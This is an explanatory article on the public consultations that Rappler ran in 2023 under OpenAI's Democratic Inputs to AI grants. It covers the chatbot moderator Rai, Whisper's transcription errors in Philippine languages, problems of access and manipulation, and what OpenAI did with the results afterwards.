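# Rappler's public consultations on rules for AI in the Philippines

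## OpenAI's call for public input and Rappler's proposal, May to September 2023

In 2023 the Philippine news organisation Rappler held public consultations on what rules artificial intelligence systems should follow. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, paid for them through Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme of ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help decide those rules. Rappler ran some discussions in an online chat room moderated by ChatGPT, and others with human moderators. It then used large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language) to turn participants' remarks into draft policies.

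### Rappler and its team

Maria Ressa founded Rappler with three fellow journalists, Beth Frondoso, Glenda Gloria and Chay Hofileña. According to the Inquirer's *IN THE KNOW*, Rappler started in 2011 as a Facebook page named Move.PH and opened its own website in January 2012. Move.PH is now Rappler's citizen engagement arm, which by Rappler's account works with communities, NGOs and government agencies on causes such as press freedom and environmental protection. Rappler was therefore familiar with workshops and public forums before it applied to OpenAI. It had also begun to set rules for its own use of AI tools, and says it was the first news group in the Philippines to publish such guidelines.

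Ressa, Rappler's chief executive, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian newspaper editor Dmitry Muratov for defending freedom of expression. Nieman Lab's *It's an existential moment* (2022) reported that by spring 2022 she had a plan to hold technology platforms accountable for the falsehoods they promote.

Gemma Mendoza led the consultation project, and at least three of the five people on the team had spent years working on problems on social media before they turned to AI. Mendoza worked at the Philippine Senate for five years before becoming a journalist, and later edited the news website of the broadcaster ABS-CBN. She heads Rappler's work against disinformation, which combines data research, fact-checking and community workshops, according to Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza*. Don Kevin Hapal, the head of data, had investigated propaganda on Facebook. One of his stories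 led Facebook to remove 220 pages, 73 accounts and 29 Instagram accounts with a combined 43 million followers, according to Rappler's *About Don Kevin Hapal*. The team list that OpenAI (2023) published with the project's code also names data scientist Gilian Uy, Ogoy San Juan and Ressa.

### What OpenAI asked for

In early May 2023, Colin Megill, co-founder of Polis, an online platform for finding points of public agreement, met seven OpenAI employees in San Francisco. The TIME article *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that one of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wanted Megill's help, and that the company hoped to avoid the mistakes of the social media companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told TIME that AI could "just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". Rappler later tested this idea on a small scale with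 its chatbot moderator.

OpenAI's call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), came out on 25 May. It starts from the premise that law leaves much of an AI system's conduct open, and that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions". Applicants could ask whether an assistant should criticise a public figure about whom people disagree, and whether it should by default take on the outlook of the median person in the world or in the user's country. They could also ask when an assistant may give medical or legal advice, or whether its answers about women's rights should change with the local culture. Applicants could also write their own questions.

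OpenAI defined a "democratic process" as one in which "a broadly representative group of people" exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome via a transparent decision making process". OpenAI explained these terms in footnotes. Who counts as representative depends on the question, so a policy that affects a minority might call for more members of that minority. Deliberation means that people come to understand one another's views and reconsider their own, and it succeeds if they end up closer together or at least better understand why they differ. The decision could come from a majority vote, elected representatives or a randomly selected jury. The decision is the most demanding part of the definition, because an ordinary focus group, a guided small-group conversation that researchers use to learn what people think and why, can include plenty of deliberation without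 reaching one.

Applications closed on 24 June, and OpenAI was to notify winners by 14 July. Each winning team then had fourteen weeks, until 20 October, to build a working prototype, engage at least 500 participants, release its code under an open-source licence and publish a report. Reviewers would consider how each team planned to measure the quality of its process, keep out trolls and fake accounts, and hear minority opinions. They would also consider scale, and OpenAI preferred processes that could run online, though it accepted that these might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person.

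OpenAI limited the grants to questions about how AI systems like its own should behave, so that it could compare a model that followed a group's recommendations with one that did not. It acknowledged that the public might also have views on AI's economic impact and on who receives the benefits, but left those subjects out. OpenAI wrote that the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions", and that it cared more about advances in method than about any particular policy a group might produce. It presented the programme as a complement to government regulation.

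The political scientist Henry Farrell objected to these terms later that year. In Programmable Mutter's *There's a model for democratizing AI*, he argued that OpenAI wanted democracy "without the politics", meaning advice it could ignore, on awkward questions it would prefer not to answer itself. The call does contain all the restrictions he describes, but OpenAI disclosed them before anyone applied. It also named "participation washing", the use of a consultation to make a decision look more inclusive than it was, among the dangers that applicants should guard against. Grantees could reasonably expect OpenAI to study their methods, but the company could choose whether to follow their findings.

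OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. According to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a joint committee of employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winning teams. Far more than ten were good enough, and the committee chose for variety. The winners had members from 12 countries, with backgrounds including law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning.

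Some of the teams worked on ways to hold the conversation, including AI-facilitated video calls for small groups, large online dialogues that searched for policies with support across political camps, and a chatbot that drew out people's values. Others worked on how to use the opinions people gave. They tried voting schemes that measure how strongly people feel, mathematical guarantees that a short list of statements represents everyone fairly, and a collection of example cases to serve as precedents.

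### Rappler's argument from social media

Rappler wanted to take part because of what social media had done to countries like the Philippines. It wrote that it had designed the process around "hard lessons learned from the social media wasteland". In Rappler's view, platforms had not been open about how they worked and had not invested in the technology and staff needed to understand local concerns, and these failures had allowed disinformation, voter manipulation, state-sponsored hate and even genocide. The harm was worst in fragile democracies in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America), where authoritarian leaders used online propaganda networks against journalists and activists.

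The same thing could happen with AI. Rappler pointed to a Stanford study that had found that most generative AI systems fell short on transparency, and concluded that people from the countries likely to be harmed should help shape the rules. The comparison with the platforms holds up well on local knowledge, since a company that does not understand a country's languages and politics will struggle to see how its news feed or chatbot goes wrong there. It is less certain that consultation would fix the problem, because Rappler's complaint against the platforms was mainly that they had kept things hidden and spent too little. A company can learn from a consultation that people want openness and local staff, but the consultation cannot make it provide either.

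Ressa had already proposed a stronger remedy. Ressa and Muratov (2022), in *A 10-point plan to address our information crisis*, blamed "opaque algorithms" and a business model built on harvesting personal data for spreading hate and falsehood. They also accused global technology companies of protecting people unequally according to their status, nationality and language. They wanted governments to require companies by law to assess the human rights risks in every country they want to enter, to have a matching level of "language and cultural competency", and to make their decisions about content moderation and algorithms public. Ressa launched the plan in Oslo in September 2022 with the signatures of nine Nobel laureates besides herself and Muratov, according to the Nobel Peace Center's *Launched action plan to support journalism and fight disinformation*.

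When it launched its chat room, Rappler (2023) itself linked the OpenAI project to the 10-point plan, describing the step as in line with the plan. Ressa had taken the plan to a Nobel Prize summit in Washington from 24 to 26 May 2023, and OpenAI published its call on the second day. In its preview of the summit, Rappler presented advances in AI as a reason the plan had become more urgent.

There is still some tension between the two efforts. Three of the plan's ten demands are addressed to democratic governments, six to the European Union and one to the United Nations, but none to a company. Ressa and Muratov also warn against leaving people's rights in the hands of technology firms. Through the grant, OpenAI invited Rappler to give it advice that it could decline.

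Rappler seems to have dealt with this by writing for more than one audience. At the launch, it said it hoped the resulting policy ideas would help lawmakers around the world. In its October invitation, Rappler (2023) added that participants' contributions would feed its research on disinformation with the partners of #FactsFirstPH. Rappler also broadened its question to participants. One version, "How should AI systems behave?", fits OpenAI's brief closely. In the October invitation, Rappler instead asked "How should AI be governed?", which covers legislatures and regulators as well as a chatbot's settings.

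### The aims, the hypothesis and the title

The project aimed to bring the experience of the Global South into the making of global AI policy and to represent diverse viewpoints, including grassroots concerns. A consultation could achieve one aim without the other. For example, a panel of English-speaking professionals in Manila would include Filipinos in a global debate but leave out most of what worries a farmer or a market vendor in the provinces.

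Rappler hypothesized that a one-size-fits-all consultation would not be enough, given how much disruption AI might cause. It therefore offered OpenAI a "multi-form and multi-layered process", in the words of a bulletin reprinted in *Artificial intelligence takes PHL by storm* (Angelo, 2023). People could type their views in the chat room, which Rappler named aiDialogue, or speak in focus groups with a human moderator, and the team would work both online and in person. Rappler said this would let people left behind by technology take part and let the team see whether participants expressed themselves differently in writing and in speech. The in-person work conflicted with OpenAI's stated preference for processes that work online, but it responded to the company's request for ways to include people with little knowledge of AI.

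This hypothesis is loose, because the size of AI's impact is a reason to consult widely and carefully but does not show that a single method will fail. A better reason to mix methods is that people differ in their internet access and in how comfortable they are with typing, which can be checked. If the same people said much the same things to a chatbot as to a human moderator, and trusted both equally, access would be the only remaining reason to run both.

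The project's official title was *Making AI Transparent and Accountable*. The title partly reflects the argument about social media, that companies should disclose how their AI systems work and answer for the harm the systems do. Rappler also applied this standard to its own consultation. It chose small private groups whose members shared a demographic background, because with few participants anyone checking the results could more easily trace each policy idea back to the remarks behind it. Rappler hoped this would build confidence in the process. A language model that condenses a long discussion into a few rules can drop a point or add one, and participants cannot object to such errors unless they can trace the rules back to the remarks. However, small groups reach fewer people, and OpenAI required at least 500 participants.

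### OpenAI as funder, supplier and audience

OpenAI had several roles in the project. It drew up the list of suggested questions and sat on the committee that chose the teams, and its nonprofit organisation provided the money. The project also relied on OpenAI's products. According to Rappler (2024), ChatGPT moderated the chat room and Whisper, the company's speech recognition system, transcribed the spoken discussions. OpenAI was to receive the results as advice on how to gather public input about the behaviour of ChatGPT and its other products.

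This matters even if everyone acts in good faith. Participants who wanted to complain about OpenAI would be typing their complaints to an OpenAI model, which would then summarise them for OpenAI. Traceable policy ideas offer some protection, since an outsider could compare the summary with the remarks. The public report and open-source code that the grant required also help. None of these safeguards gave participants or Rappler any say over what OpenAI did next.

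In September, the teams presented their work at a Demo Day. According to the transcript in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), an OpenAI employee told them that "we need to seriously question who has the authority and legitimacy" to create a system that reflects the democratic will. The employee added that OpenAI had given the grantees this question because it was hard. This was candid but also a little circular, because a committee that OpenAI had set up gave the grantees their task.

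Rappler launched the chat room to the public on 16 September 2023, at its Social Good Summit in Metro Manila, and announced that it had created the chatbot moderator "in partnership with OpenAI". Ressa asked the audience to join in: "Let's let Filipino voices be heard in determining policy for large language models."

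## How the chatbot and in-person consultations were run, September to November 2023

Rappler's process had three parts. Individuals answered online surveys, and small groups typed their views to a chatbot moderator in aiDialogue. Rappler also held combined sessions, online and in person, in which the same participants talked with both the chatbot and a human moderator. *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an attendee's notes on the September Demo Day, lists the parts slightly differently, as offline focus groups, online focus groups and a survey. According to the notes, the offline groups were meant to bring out more nuance.

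Rappler ran two surveys, one as a pop-up on its website and the other shared through community links. A survey can reach far more people than a moderated discussion, but no moderator is there to ask respondents what they meant. Rappler described the whole process as combining the quantitative nature of survey research with the depth of focus groups. The surveys probably reached mostly people who already read Rappler or had some contact with its communities, so the results would describe that audience better than Filipinos in general. Rappler's articles on the project give neither the survey questions nor the number of responses.

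### Recruitment, dates and numbers

Recruitment began at the launch on 16 September, when people at the Social Good Summit could connect to the chat room on the spot. According to the bulletin reprinted by Angelo, a columnist for an Iloilo newspaper, Rappler then planned to offer access at its roadshows and other in-person events, and anyone else could ask to join by email. Angelo also took part in a session with the chatbot.

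The first roadshow stop was on 6 October at the Iloilo City campus of the University of the Philippines Visayas, in the central Philippines. Rappler reported that around 300 students, media professionals, government representatives and academics attended. Rappler tested the consultation process during the roadshow, but 300 is the attendance for the whole event, not the number of people consulted.

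Many of the people Rappler recruited at these events would have heard speakers on technology first. In Manila, the opening panel included Ressa and Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who exposed the company's internal research. In Iloilo, a professor called for clear guidelines on AI in universities, and Ted Aldwin Ong of the local media council said Western guidelines were often of little use to local journalists. The talks may have helped, because the Demo Day notes list participants' knowledge of AI among Rappler's difficulties. But Rappler hosted both events, and participants who had just listened to a panel on the harms of technology might raise those harms more readily.

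Rappler (2023) offered two online sessions for people who could not attend in person, at 5 pm and 9 pm on Tuesday 17 October, of about 90 minutes each. Anyone could sign up. By 19 October, the day before OpenAI's deadline, the team had held 15 consultations in aiDialogue. Four were combined sessions, and the other 11 used only the chatbot. Rappler planned to hold more in person in the following weeks, and later dated the consultations to September through November. It put the total at "over a dozen", so it is unclear how many it added after 19 October.

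Rappler said the participants came from all over the Philippines and from various sectors. The project aimed to include grassroots concerns, but Rappler's articles do not give a headcount or a breakdown by age, sex, income or region. So it is hard to tell how far the sessions reached beyond the students, journalists and officials who tend to come to events like the one in Iloilo.

To reach OpenAI's minimum of 500 participants, fifteen discussions would need to average about 33 people each, far too many for a small-group conversation. If Rappler met the target by the deadline, most of the 500 must have answered surveys without taking part in any discussion.

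### A session with the chatbot

Rai, the chatbot moderator, was ChatGPT with written instructions from Rappler to act as a focus group moderator. Rappler did not train a new model, and the moderator worked from whatever the participants typed. Rappler later reused the name for a news chatbot, which it calls "vastly different". In *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI*, an interview published by DW Akademie, the media development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Rappler says the news chatbot relies largely on information from Rappler's website.

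Participants registered and logged in to the chat room. The chatbot, Rai, then asked the group about rules for AI, and participants typed their answers. Rai summarised the answers and asked follow-up questions. Towards the end, it drafted policy ideas from the discussion, and each participant voted on them.

The follow-up questions are the main advantage over a written survey. Someone who writes that AI should be transparent might mean that companies should publish what data they use, or that a chatbot should tell people it is a machine, and these would lead to quite different rules. A good moderator would ask which they meant. Rappler reported that Rai asked follow-up questions, but its articles include no exchanges from the sessions, so readers cannot judge how well the chatbot did this.

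The vote let participants reject an idea that misrepresented them while they still remembered the conversation. The check was limited, since someone who agreed with half of an idea could not show this with a simple yes or no. Rappler's articles do not describe the voting options or report the results. According to OpenAI, many of the other grant teams presented each statement with the proportion of participants who supported it. In a small group, such a figure would mostly help to show whether the chatbot had understood the participants, and would be very weak evidence of national opinion.

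Rappler kept participants anonymous to protect their privacy, reduce name-calling and keep the discussion on topic. Anonymity probably also made it easier for a student or a junior employee to disagree with someone more senior. But participants cannot tell whether two accounts in the chat belong to the same person, or whether several people have agreed beforehand what to write. Registration gives the organiser some control over this, and a small group is easier to check than an open forum.

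Rappler had planned small private groups of people with similar backgrounds so that the team could easily trace ideas and see what kind of group each came from. If students and government employees meet separately and both ask for the same rule, that is better evidence of broad support than the same request from one mixed group in which a few confident people do most of the talking.

But people in separate groups cannot answer each other. If students want freedom to use AI in their coursework and teachers want strict limits, neither side hears the other's reasons, and the team has to deal with the conflict afterwards. Deliberation in OpenAI's sense can therefore cover only the differences within each group. It is also unclear how Rappler kept to this design in the online sessions of 17 October, since the invitation asked people to choose a time slot and did not mention sorting them by background.

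### The spoken discussions

In the spoken discussions, a human moderator asked the questions and the team recorded the answers. Whisper transcribed the recordings. A large language model then analysed the transcripts and drafted policy ideas, much as Rai did with the typed answers. Participants spoke languages including Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, the main language of Iloilo.

Whisper transcribed the spoken answers, and its errors sometimes changed what a speaker had meant. Answers in the chat room were typed, so anyone with access to them can compare a participant's own words with the policy idea. A transcript can make sense and still be wrong, so checking a spoken answer properly requires going back to the recording with someone who understands the language.

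The two routes may also have given participants different chances to object. Rai drafted its ideas during the session, while everyone was still there to vote on them. The team could analyse a spoken discussion only after it had a transcript, and by then the participants may have gone home. Rappler does not mention in its articles whether it later showed them the results.

The combined sessions let Rappler see which kind of moderator the same people were more comfortable with, which is better than comparing separate groups who might differ in age or education. The attendee who took the Demo Day notes wondered whether people might say things online that they would not say face to face, and a combined session is a reasonable way to find out. The order of the two discussions matters, though, because someone who has already spent an hour talking about AI will have more to say in the second, or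 may be tired of the subject. Rappler could have allowed for this by letting some groups start with the chatbot and others with the human moderator, but its articles do not give the order, and only four combined sessions had been held by 19 October.

### From policy ideas to constitutional policies

Each session produced its own policy ideas, for a total of 95 by 19 October. Rappler's next step was to pool the ideas from the separate groups and refine them into what it called constitutional policies, general rules precise enough to be enforced. "Constitutional" here probably refers to a set of rules for AI models, not to the Philippine constitution. At Demo Day, according to the transcript published by OpenAI, an OpenAI employee spoke of drafting "a constitution or rules of behavior for models" that would be useful in practice and hold up in unusual cases.

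To pool the ideas, someone has to decide which ones are the same and what to do when two conflict. This is hard because two groups can both ask for "accountability" and want different things. The Demo Day notes list measuring coherence and contradiction as one of Rappler's challenges. A rule that merges ideas from five groups can be traced to the original remarks only if the team records which ideas it combined and how it changed them.

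Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the grant programme, told the Demo Day audience that he had asked the teams to fill in "process cards", which set out the inputs and outputs of a consultation process and how to evaluate it. The teams were also to write "run reports" on what happened in each trial. He wanted AI companies and other teams to be able to reuse the processes. For general readers, Rappler attached a longer preliminary report to its article on the first 15 consultations, explaining how it had run the experiment.

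Rappler used a policy on human oversight and liability as an example of refinement at Demo Day. For this example, the attendee's notes contain only the label "human oversight / liability". They leave out what participants had said, which group the idea came from, the chatbot's first draft and the final rule. The launch at the summit is also in the notes, so Rappler had held public sessions for at most two weeks when it presented the example.

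Refining the label into an enforceable rule would take a lot of work. Oversight means that a person supervises an AI system and can step in, while liability concerns who is responsible for any harm. The rule would have to specify which uses of AI need a supervisor, what that person may overrule, and whether the company, the user or the supervisor is responsible when the supervisor approves a bad decision. A participant who says that humans should stay in charge has not answered these questions, so whoever writes the detailed rule has to choose the answers.

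Rappler found that language models were not good enough at this and that human experts had to help. Experts can make a rule workable, but their additions do not come from the participants, who might disagree with them. A final vote on the refined rules would be one way to find out. Another grant team, Collective Dialogues, found that people still considered a process that used AI trustworthy and legitimate when it included steps without AI, such as a final vote or an expert review. Rappler's articles describe the expert review as necessary but do not mention a vote by all the groups on the finished policies.

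Rappler asked both how AI should be "governed" and how AI systems should "behave", and the oversight example also shows why the difference matters. Someone asked about behaviour might propose that a chatbot should admit when it is unsure, and OpenAI could try to train its models to do so. Liability, however, is a matter for lawmakers and courts, and no change to a chatbot's behaviour can settle it. A thoughtful answer to the broader question could therefore have led to a policy that OpenAI had not asked for and could not carry out alone.

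The difference also affects comparisons between groups. If Rai asked some groups about governance and others about behaviour, one group might propose laws and another better chatbot answers simply because they heard different questions. Rappler's articles do not record the wording each group received.

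## What the consultations found, and the problems of language, access and manipulation

By 19 October 2023, Rappler's 15 sessions had produced 95 initial policy ideas. Rappler took this as a sign that large language models can draw policy proposals out of typed and spoken discussions with many kinds of people. The number is weak evidence, because a language model will draft as many ideas as it is told to. Groups that met separately may also have arrived at the same idea, so there were probably fewer than 95 distinct ones. To judge the ideas, readers would need to know how many participants supported each one and how closely it matched what they had said.

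### The call for transparency

Rappler named transparency as one of the participants' key concerns. Its Demo Day example, a policy on human oversight and liability, suggests that they also cared about those issues. Rappler's article does not specify what participants wanted companies to disclose. Participants may have picked up some of their concern about transparency from Rappler, since Ressa had campaigned against "opaque algorithms" and the project's official title called for transparent AI. The concern could still be sincere, but people recruited by a different organisation might have put something else first, such as jobs.

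Rappler linked the concern to a 2023 Stanford index that scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. Most generative AI systems scored poorly. On training data and computing power, the participants' complaint still held up two years later. In the index's December 2025 edition, OpenAI earned one of 29 possible points on the indicators for these subjects, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The point was for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI did not disclose which companies license data to it, how much it pays the people who prepare training data, or what share of the training text is in each language. The 29 indicators are only part of the index, and the assessment covers o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI has since released newer models.

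The missing language figures matter particularly in the Philippines because, without them, Filipinos cannot tell whether a chatbot answers poorly in Hiligaynon because it was trained on very little Hiligaynon text or for some other reason.

### Human and chatbot moderators

More participants found the human-moderated discussions engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, and Rappler reported that these discussions also made them feel heard. Participants recognised that a chatbot could reach more people. In October 2023 Rappler called this "initial feedback" and gave no percentages. In January 2024 it wrote, without that qualification, that participants found these discussions more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy, which makes the result sound more settled than it was.

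By 19 October only four groups had tried both kinds of moderator in a combined session. Rappler did not assign people to moderators at random, and it evaluated its own process. The self-evaluation is less worrying than usual because Rappler had built the chatbot moderator and had good reason to hope people would like it.

A bigger difficulty is that participants typed to the chatbot but spoke to the human moderator. Someone who dislikes typing, or who finds it easier to explain a worry aloud in Tagalog, would prefer the human-moderated session even if the chatbot were an excellent moderator. To separate the two effects, Rappler would have needed some groups in which a human moderator typed in the chat room or the chatbot spoke. The feedback does show that people who had tried the chatbot did not yet see it as a full substitute for a human moderator, but it doesn't show how much of the problem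 was the chatbot's moderating and how much was having to type.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) avoided this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* with a survey experiment on 1,850 German adults. They preregistered their design and analysis plan before collecting any data. Each respondent read six short descriptions of tasks in running an online discussion, such as summarising contributions or flagging disruptive behaviour. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI tools and three to human moderators, and after each description they asked how interested the respondent would be in joining such a session.

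When humans did the task, 47.4% of responses showed a willingness to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. Expectations of quality were also lower for AI, with 47.5% of ratings above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 56.9% for humans. Of the 761 respondents asked why they had shown no interest in at least one AI-run session, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

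None of the respondents took part in a discussion, so the experiment measures how people react to the idea of an AI moderator. Rappler's feedback came from people who had agreed to join a session. Its online invitation in October said they would spend an hour and a half with Rai, which probably put off some of the people who most disliked the idea. If so, the two results reflect objections at different stages, with some people staying away and some of those who came still preferring a human.

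In an earlier version of the paper, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive of AI moderation. They cite other research in which participants were more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation. They also warn that the effect may differ between countries, so the seven-point gap may not apply to Filipinos.

The results on who was reluctant are probably more useful to an organiser than the average result. People who saw greater risks in AI were more put off by an AI facilitator, while those who saw benefits were put off less or not at all. Views about technology in general made no difference. Losing people who are afraid of AI is likely to matter more in a consultation about rules for AI than in one about bus routes, because they are the ones most likely to ask for strict rules. The respondents were also particularly wary of using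 AI to summarise contributions and combine opinions, which were among Rai's main tasks, though they accepted AI fact-checking about as readily as human fact-checking.

Rappler's decision to offer human moderators therefore makes sense as a way to keep wary people in the process, even if a chatbot can run more sessions.

### Errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon

The format participants preferred was also the one subject to Whisper's transcription errors, some of which significantly changed participants' meaning. In October 2023 Rappler said the problem was with audio from "non-native English speakers", which might suggest accented English. In January it specified that the errors occurred in spoken Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. OpenAI reported the errors in its review of the grants and attributed them to known differences in how well tools like Whisper perform across languages.

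Rappler's articles do not give examples of the errors, but the American Archive of Public Broadcasting found some in the same year. Its *Assessment of Whisper AI as a Tagalog Language Transcription Tool* (2023) describes how Whisper turned "hanggang ngayon", which means "until now", into "hanggang ayon". The first word ends with the same "ng" sound that begins the second, and Whisper transcribed it only once. "Ayon" is a real Tagalog word, used to express approval, so a spelling check would not catch the mistake. Whisper also sometimes repeated the same text for minutes of a recording.

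Suppose a participant says in Tagalog that a bank should not let AI decide who gets a loan, and Whisper misses the word "hindi", meaning "not". The transcript then records the participant as favouring the practice. A language model summarising the discussion has only the transcript, so it counts the sentence as support for automated lending. It might then draft a policy idea, in good English, that banks may use AI to approve loans provided they tell the customer. A reader could trace this reasonable-looking idea back to a line in the transcript, so the traceability Rappler relied on would give false confidence in an idea based on a transcription error.

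A stretch of repeated text replaces what the person said at that point, and a model looking for the main themes may treat the repeated sentence as something the group felt strongly about.

Whisper can also invent text, which is harder to spot than garbled words because it reads well. In an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2024), more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers said that Whisper makes up phrases or whole sentences. One researcher, Allison Koenecke, found that nearly 40% of the inventions were harmful or concerning because they could misrepresent the speaker. Cortico's *Evaluating OpenAI’s Whisper on Community Conversations*, which used recordings much like Rappler's, compared machine transcripts with human ones and found that Whisper occasionally added plausible phrases that nobody had said, sometimes changing the meaning of a sentence.

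Many Filipinos also mix Tagalog and English in one sentence, which is known as Taglish. Discussing AI probably encourages this, since so much of the vocabulary is English. Geneva Graduate Institute's *Why AI still doesn’t understand how we speak* uses the example of Ghana, where people switch between English and Twi, to explain that developers usually train speech recognition on standard speech in a single language, so accuracy drops sharply when people mix languages. Rappler's problem is common to many multilingual countries, although OpenAI singled out only Rappler's experience of it among the grant teams.

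Speech recognition for Taglish has since become good enough for Philippine courts to adopt it. Chief Justice Alexander Gesmundo described a pilot in the Sandiganbayan, the country's anti-corruption court, and 41 other courts. Magzter's *All courts set to use AI-powered voice-to-text transcription* gives the results. The courts used the Scriptix platform, not Whisper, and reported that transcription took about half as long on average. Accuracy rose from 70% to as high as 95% as court staff kept using the system.

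That is a large improvement, but 95% was the best result, and court hearings are in some ways easier to transcribe than focus groups. Lawyers and witnesses mostly speak in turn, and trained stenographers can correct the text. If 95% is the share of words transcribed correctly, a 90-minute discussion of about 12,000 words would still contain about 600 errors. Most would be harmless, but the standard measure, word error rate, counts a lost "hindi" ("not") the same as a lost filler word, so the organizers of a consultation need to know how often errors changed the meaning as well. A single figure for courts around the country also doesn't show how well the tool handles Binisaya or Hiligaynon.

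A chatbot that listened and spoke would help people who do not like to type. It would also bring speech recognition errors into the live conversation, though participants could correct them on the spot. Kadoma (2026) cites research in which automatic subtitles at conferences left non-native English speakers frustrated and confused. Kadoma also cites a study in which recognition errors made Black speakers more self-conscious than white speakers and lowered their self-esteem. If the chatbot keeps misunderstanding someone's Hiligaynon, that person may well stop talking, and the transcript will not show what they would have said.

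### Who could take part

About 73% of the Philippines has an internet connection, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. More than a quarter of the country, which has over 7,000 islands, is therefore out of reach of an online chat room. The government is trying to close the gap with a national broadband network and free Wi-Fi in places such as schools and health centres. Rappler held in-person sessions to address the same gap, but they helped only people who could get to them.

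Lack of knowledge about AI is a separate obstacle that better internet connections do not remove. A Philippine roadmap for AI described by Manila Bulletin (2026) calls the country a "high-usage, low-readiness" environment. The discussions behind the roadmap also raised infrastructure gaps and dependence on foreign technology as problems, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that published the findings. Someone can use a chatbot every day without ever having considered who should be liable for its mistakes. An organiser can explain the issues before asking for views, but the explanation will influence the answers.

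OpenAI reported that most of the other grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with little or no internet access, partly because the recruitment platforms did not reach them. Some teams found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave. Rappler's online sessions could easily have had the same bias. Because an AI moderator also puts off people who worry about AI, as the German study found, an online consultation run by a chatbot could lose sceptics both in recruitment and when they learn that a chatbot will run the discussion.

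The teams tried different remedies. Ubuntu-AI built a platform that pays African artists and designers for contributing information about their work to machine learning. Another project, which had no funding for recruitment, used snowballing, in which participants bring in people they know. *Recursive Public*, by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, describes an experiment with around a thousand people. Snowballing costs little and can reach many people quickly, but people tend to know others like themselves. Rappler's community contacts have the same weakness, although a local organisation that farmers or market vendors already trust can bring in people whom no online panel would find.

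### Manipulated opinion

Rappler warned that online mobs and disinformation networks had "hacked" civic spaces on the internet by manipulating public opinion. It wrote that a survey in such conditions might be "merely measuring the impact of systemic manipulation" instead of gathering democratic input. Its article draws this lesson from social media and does not report an attack on the consultations themselves.

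Fake participants are the easier form of manipulation to handle, since an organiser can check identities or meet people in person. OpenAI had asked all its applicants to plan for trolls and fake accounts, so the threat was not unique to the Philippines.

Rappler's warning also applies to real people who honestly repeat what a propaganda campaign has taught them, which is harder to prevent. Suppose a network spends months spreading the false claim that a proposed AI law would let the government read private messages, and a survey then finds that most people oppose the law. Every respondent is real and sincere, so identity checks would find nothing wrong, but the result partly measures how well the campaign worked. Rappler had particular reason to consider this because it had spent years researching propaganda networks in the Philippines.

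Discussion offers some protection against false claims, because a moderator can reveal them by asking people why they hold a view. Rappler's head of data told DW Akademie that AI-moderated discussions complement its surveys with qualitative information, which is a good use for them. But the moderator needs to know local politics to recognise that a claim is false. People with similar backgrounds may also have all heard the same falsehood, and nobody may think to question it.

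Many of the grant teams found that public opinion on their questions changed often, even from day to day. This makes manipulation harder to detect, since a sudden swing might come from a news story, a good argument or an organised campaign. OpenAI concluded that a consultation should be thorough enough to capture people's more stable values, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect real changes. Repeating a consultation would help expose a short campaign, but it would do little against propaganda that has influenced people for years.

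### Why the drafts needed experts

Rappler concluded that language models were limited in their ability to write enforceable policies and that human experts had to add nuance and detail. This is partly because a summary keeps what several people have in common, which is usually the most general part of what they said. Five participants with different complaints about secrecy can all agree that AI companies should be transparent, but nobody could enforce that, because a company could publish almost anything and say it had complied. OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* makes a related point about summaries, arguing that participation is supposed to preserve complexity and a variety of opinions.

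The Stanford index gives an idea of the work that remains. A developer earns the point for disclosing training languages only if it lists every language that makes up at least 1% of the model's training text, with each proportion to two significant figures. An outsider can check whether a company has done this. Participants in a 90-minute discussion are unlikely to propose such a rule, and a model that uses only their remarks has no basis for choosing 1% over 5% or 0.1%.

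The choice of threshold could decide whether the rule helps the people who asked for it. If Hiligaynon makes up less than 1% of a model's training text, which seems likely, a company could meet the standard without mentioning the language. A Hiligaynon speaker from Iloilo would probably notice this even if an expert in AI regulation missed it. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one could probably draft the precise wording and suggest several thresholds, but someone would still have to choose among them. The participants are well placed to say which one covers their language.

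## What OpenAI, critics and Rappler did with the project, 2024 to 2026

### OpenAI's Collective Alignment team

On 16 January 2024 OpenAI announced a new team, Collective Alignment, to continue the work of the grants. The team's researchers and engineers would build a system to collect public input on model behaviour and encode it in the company's models. They would also run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. Among the programme's lessons, OpenAI cited the transcription errors in Rappler's consultations. This lesson concerned the consultation tools rather than what Filipinos wanted from AI.

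Three months later Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, gave a talk that OpenAI published as *Collective Alignment* (2024). He said the team was building the input system and working some of the prototypes into how OpenAI develops and releases its models. He cited five of the grant projects as examples, but not Rappler's. He argued, much as Rappler had, that people outside the company should be able to teach a model about their own context. He added that a model that worked better in a local language would bring in more paying customers.

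In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. When it revised the document in February 2025, it reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that around 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies. OpenAI said the early results had led directly to some changes but did not specify which.

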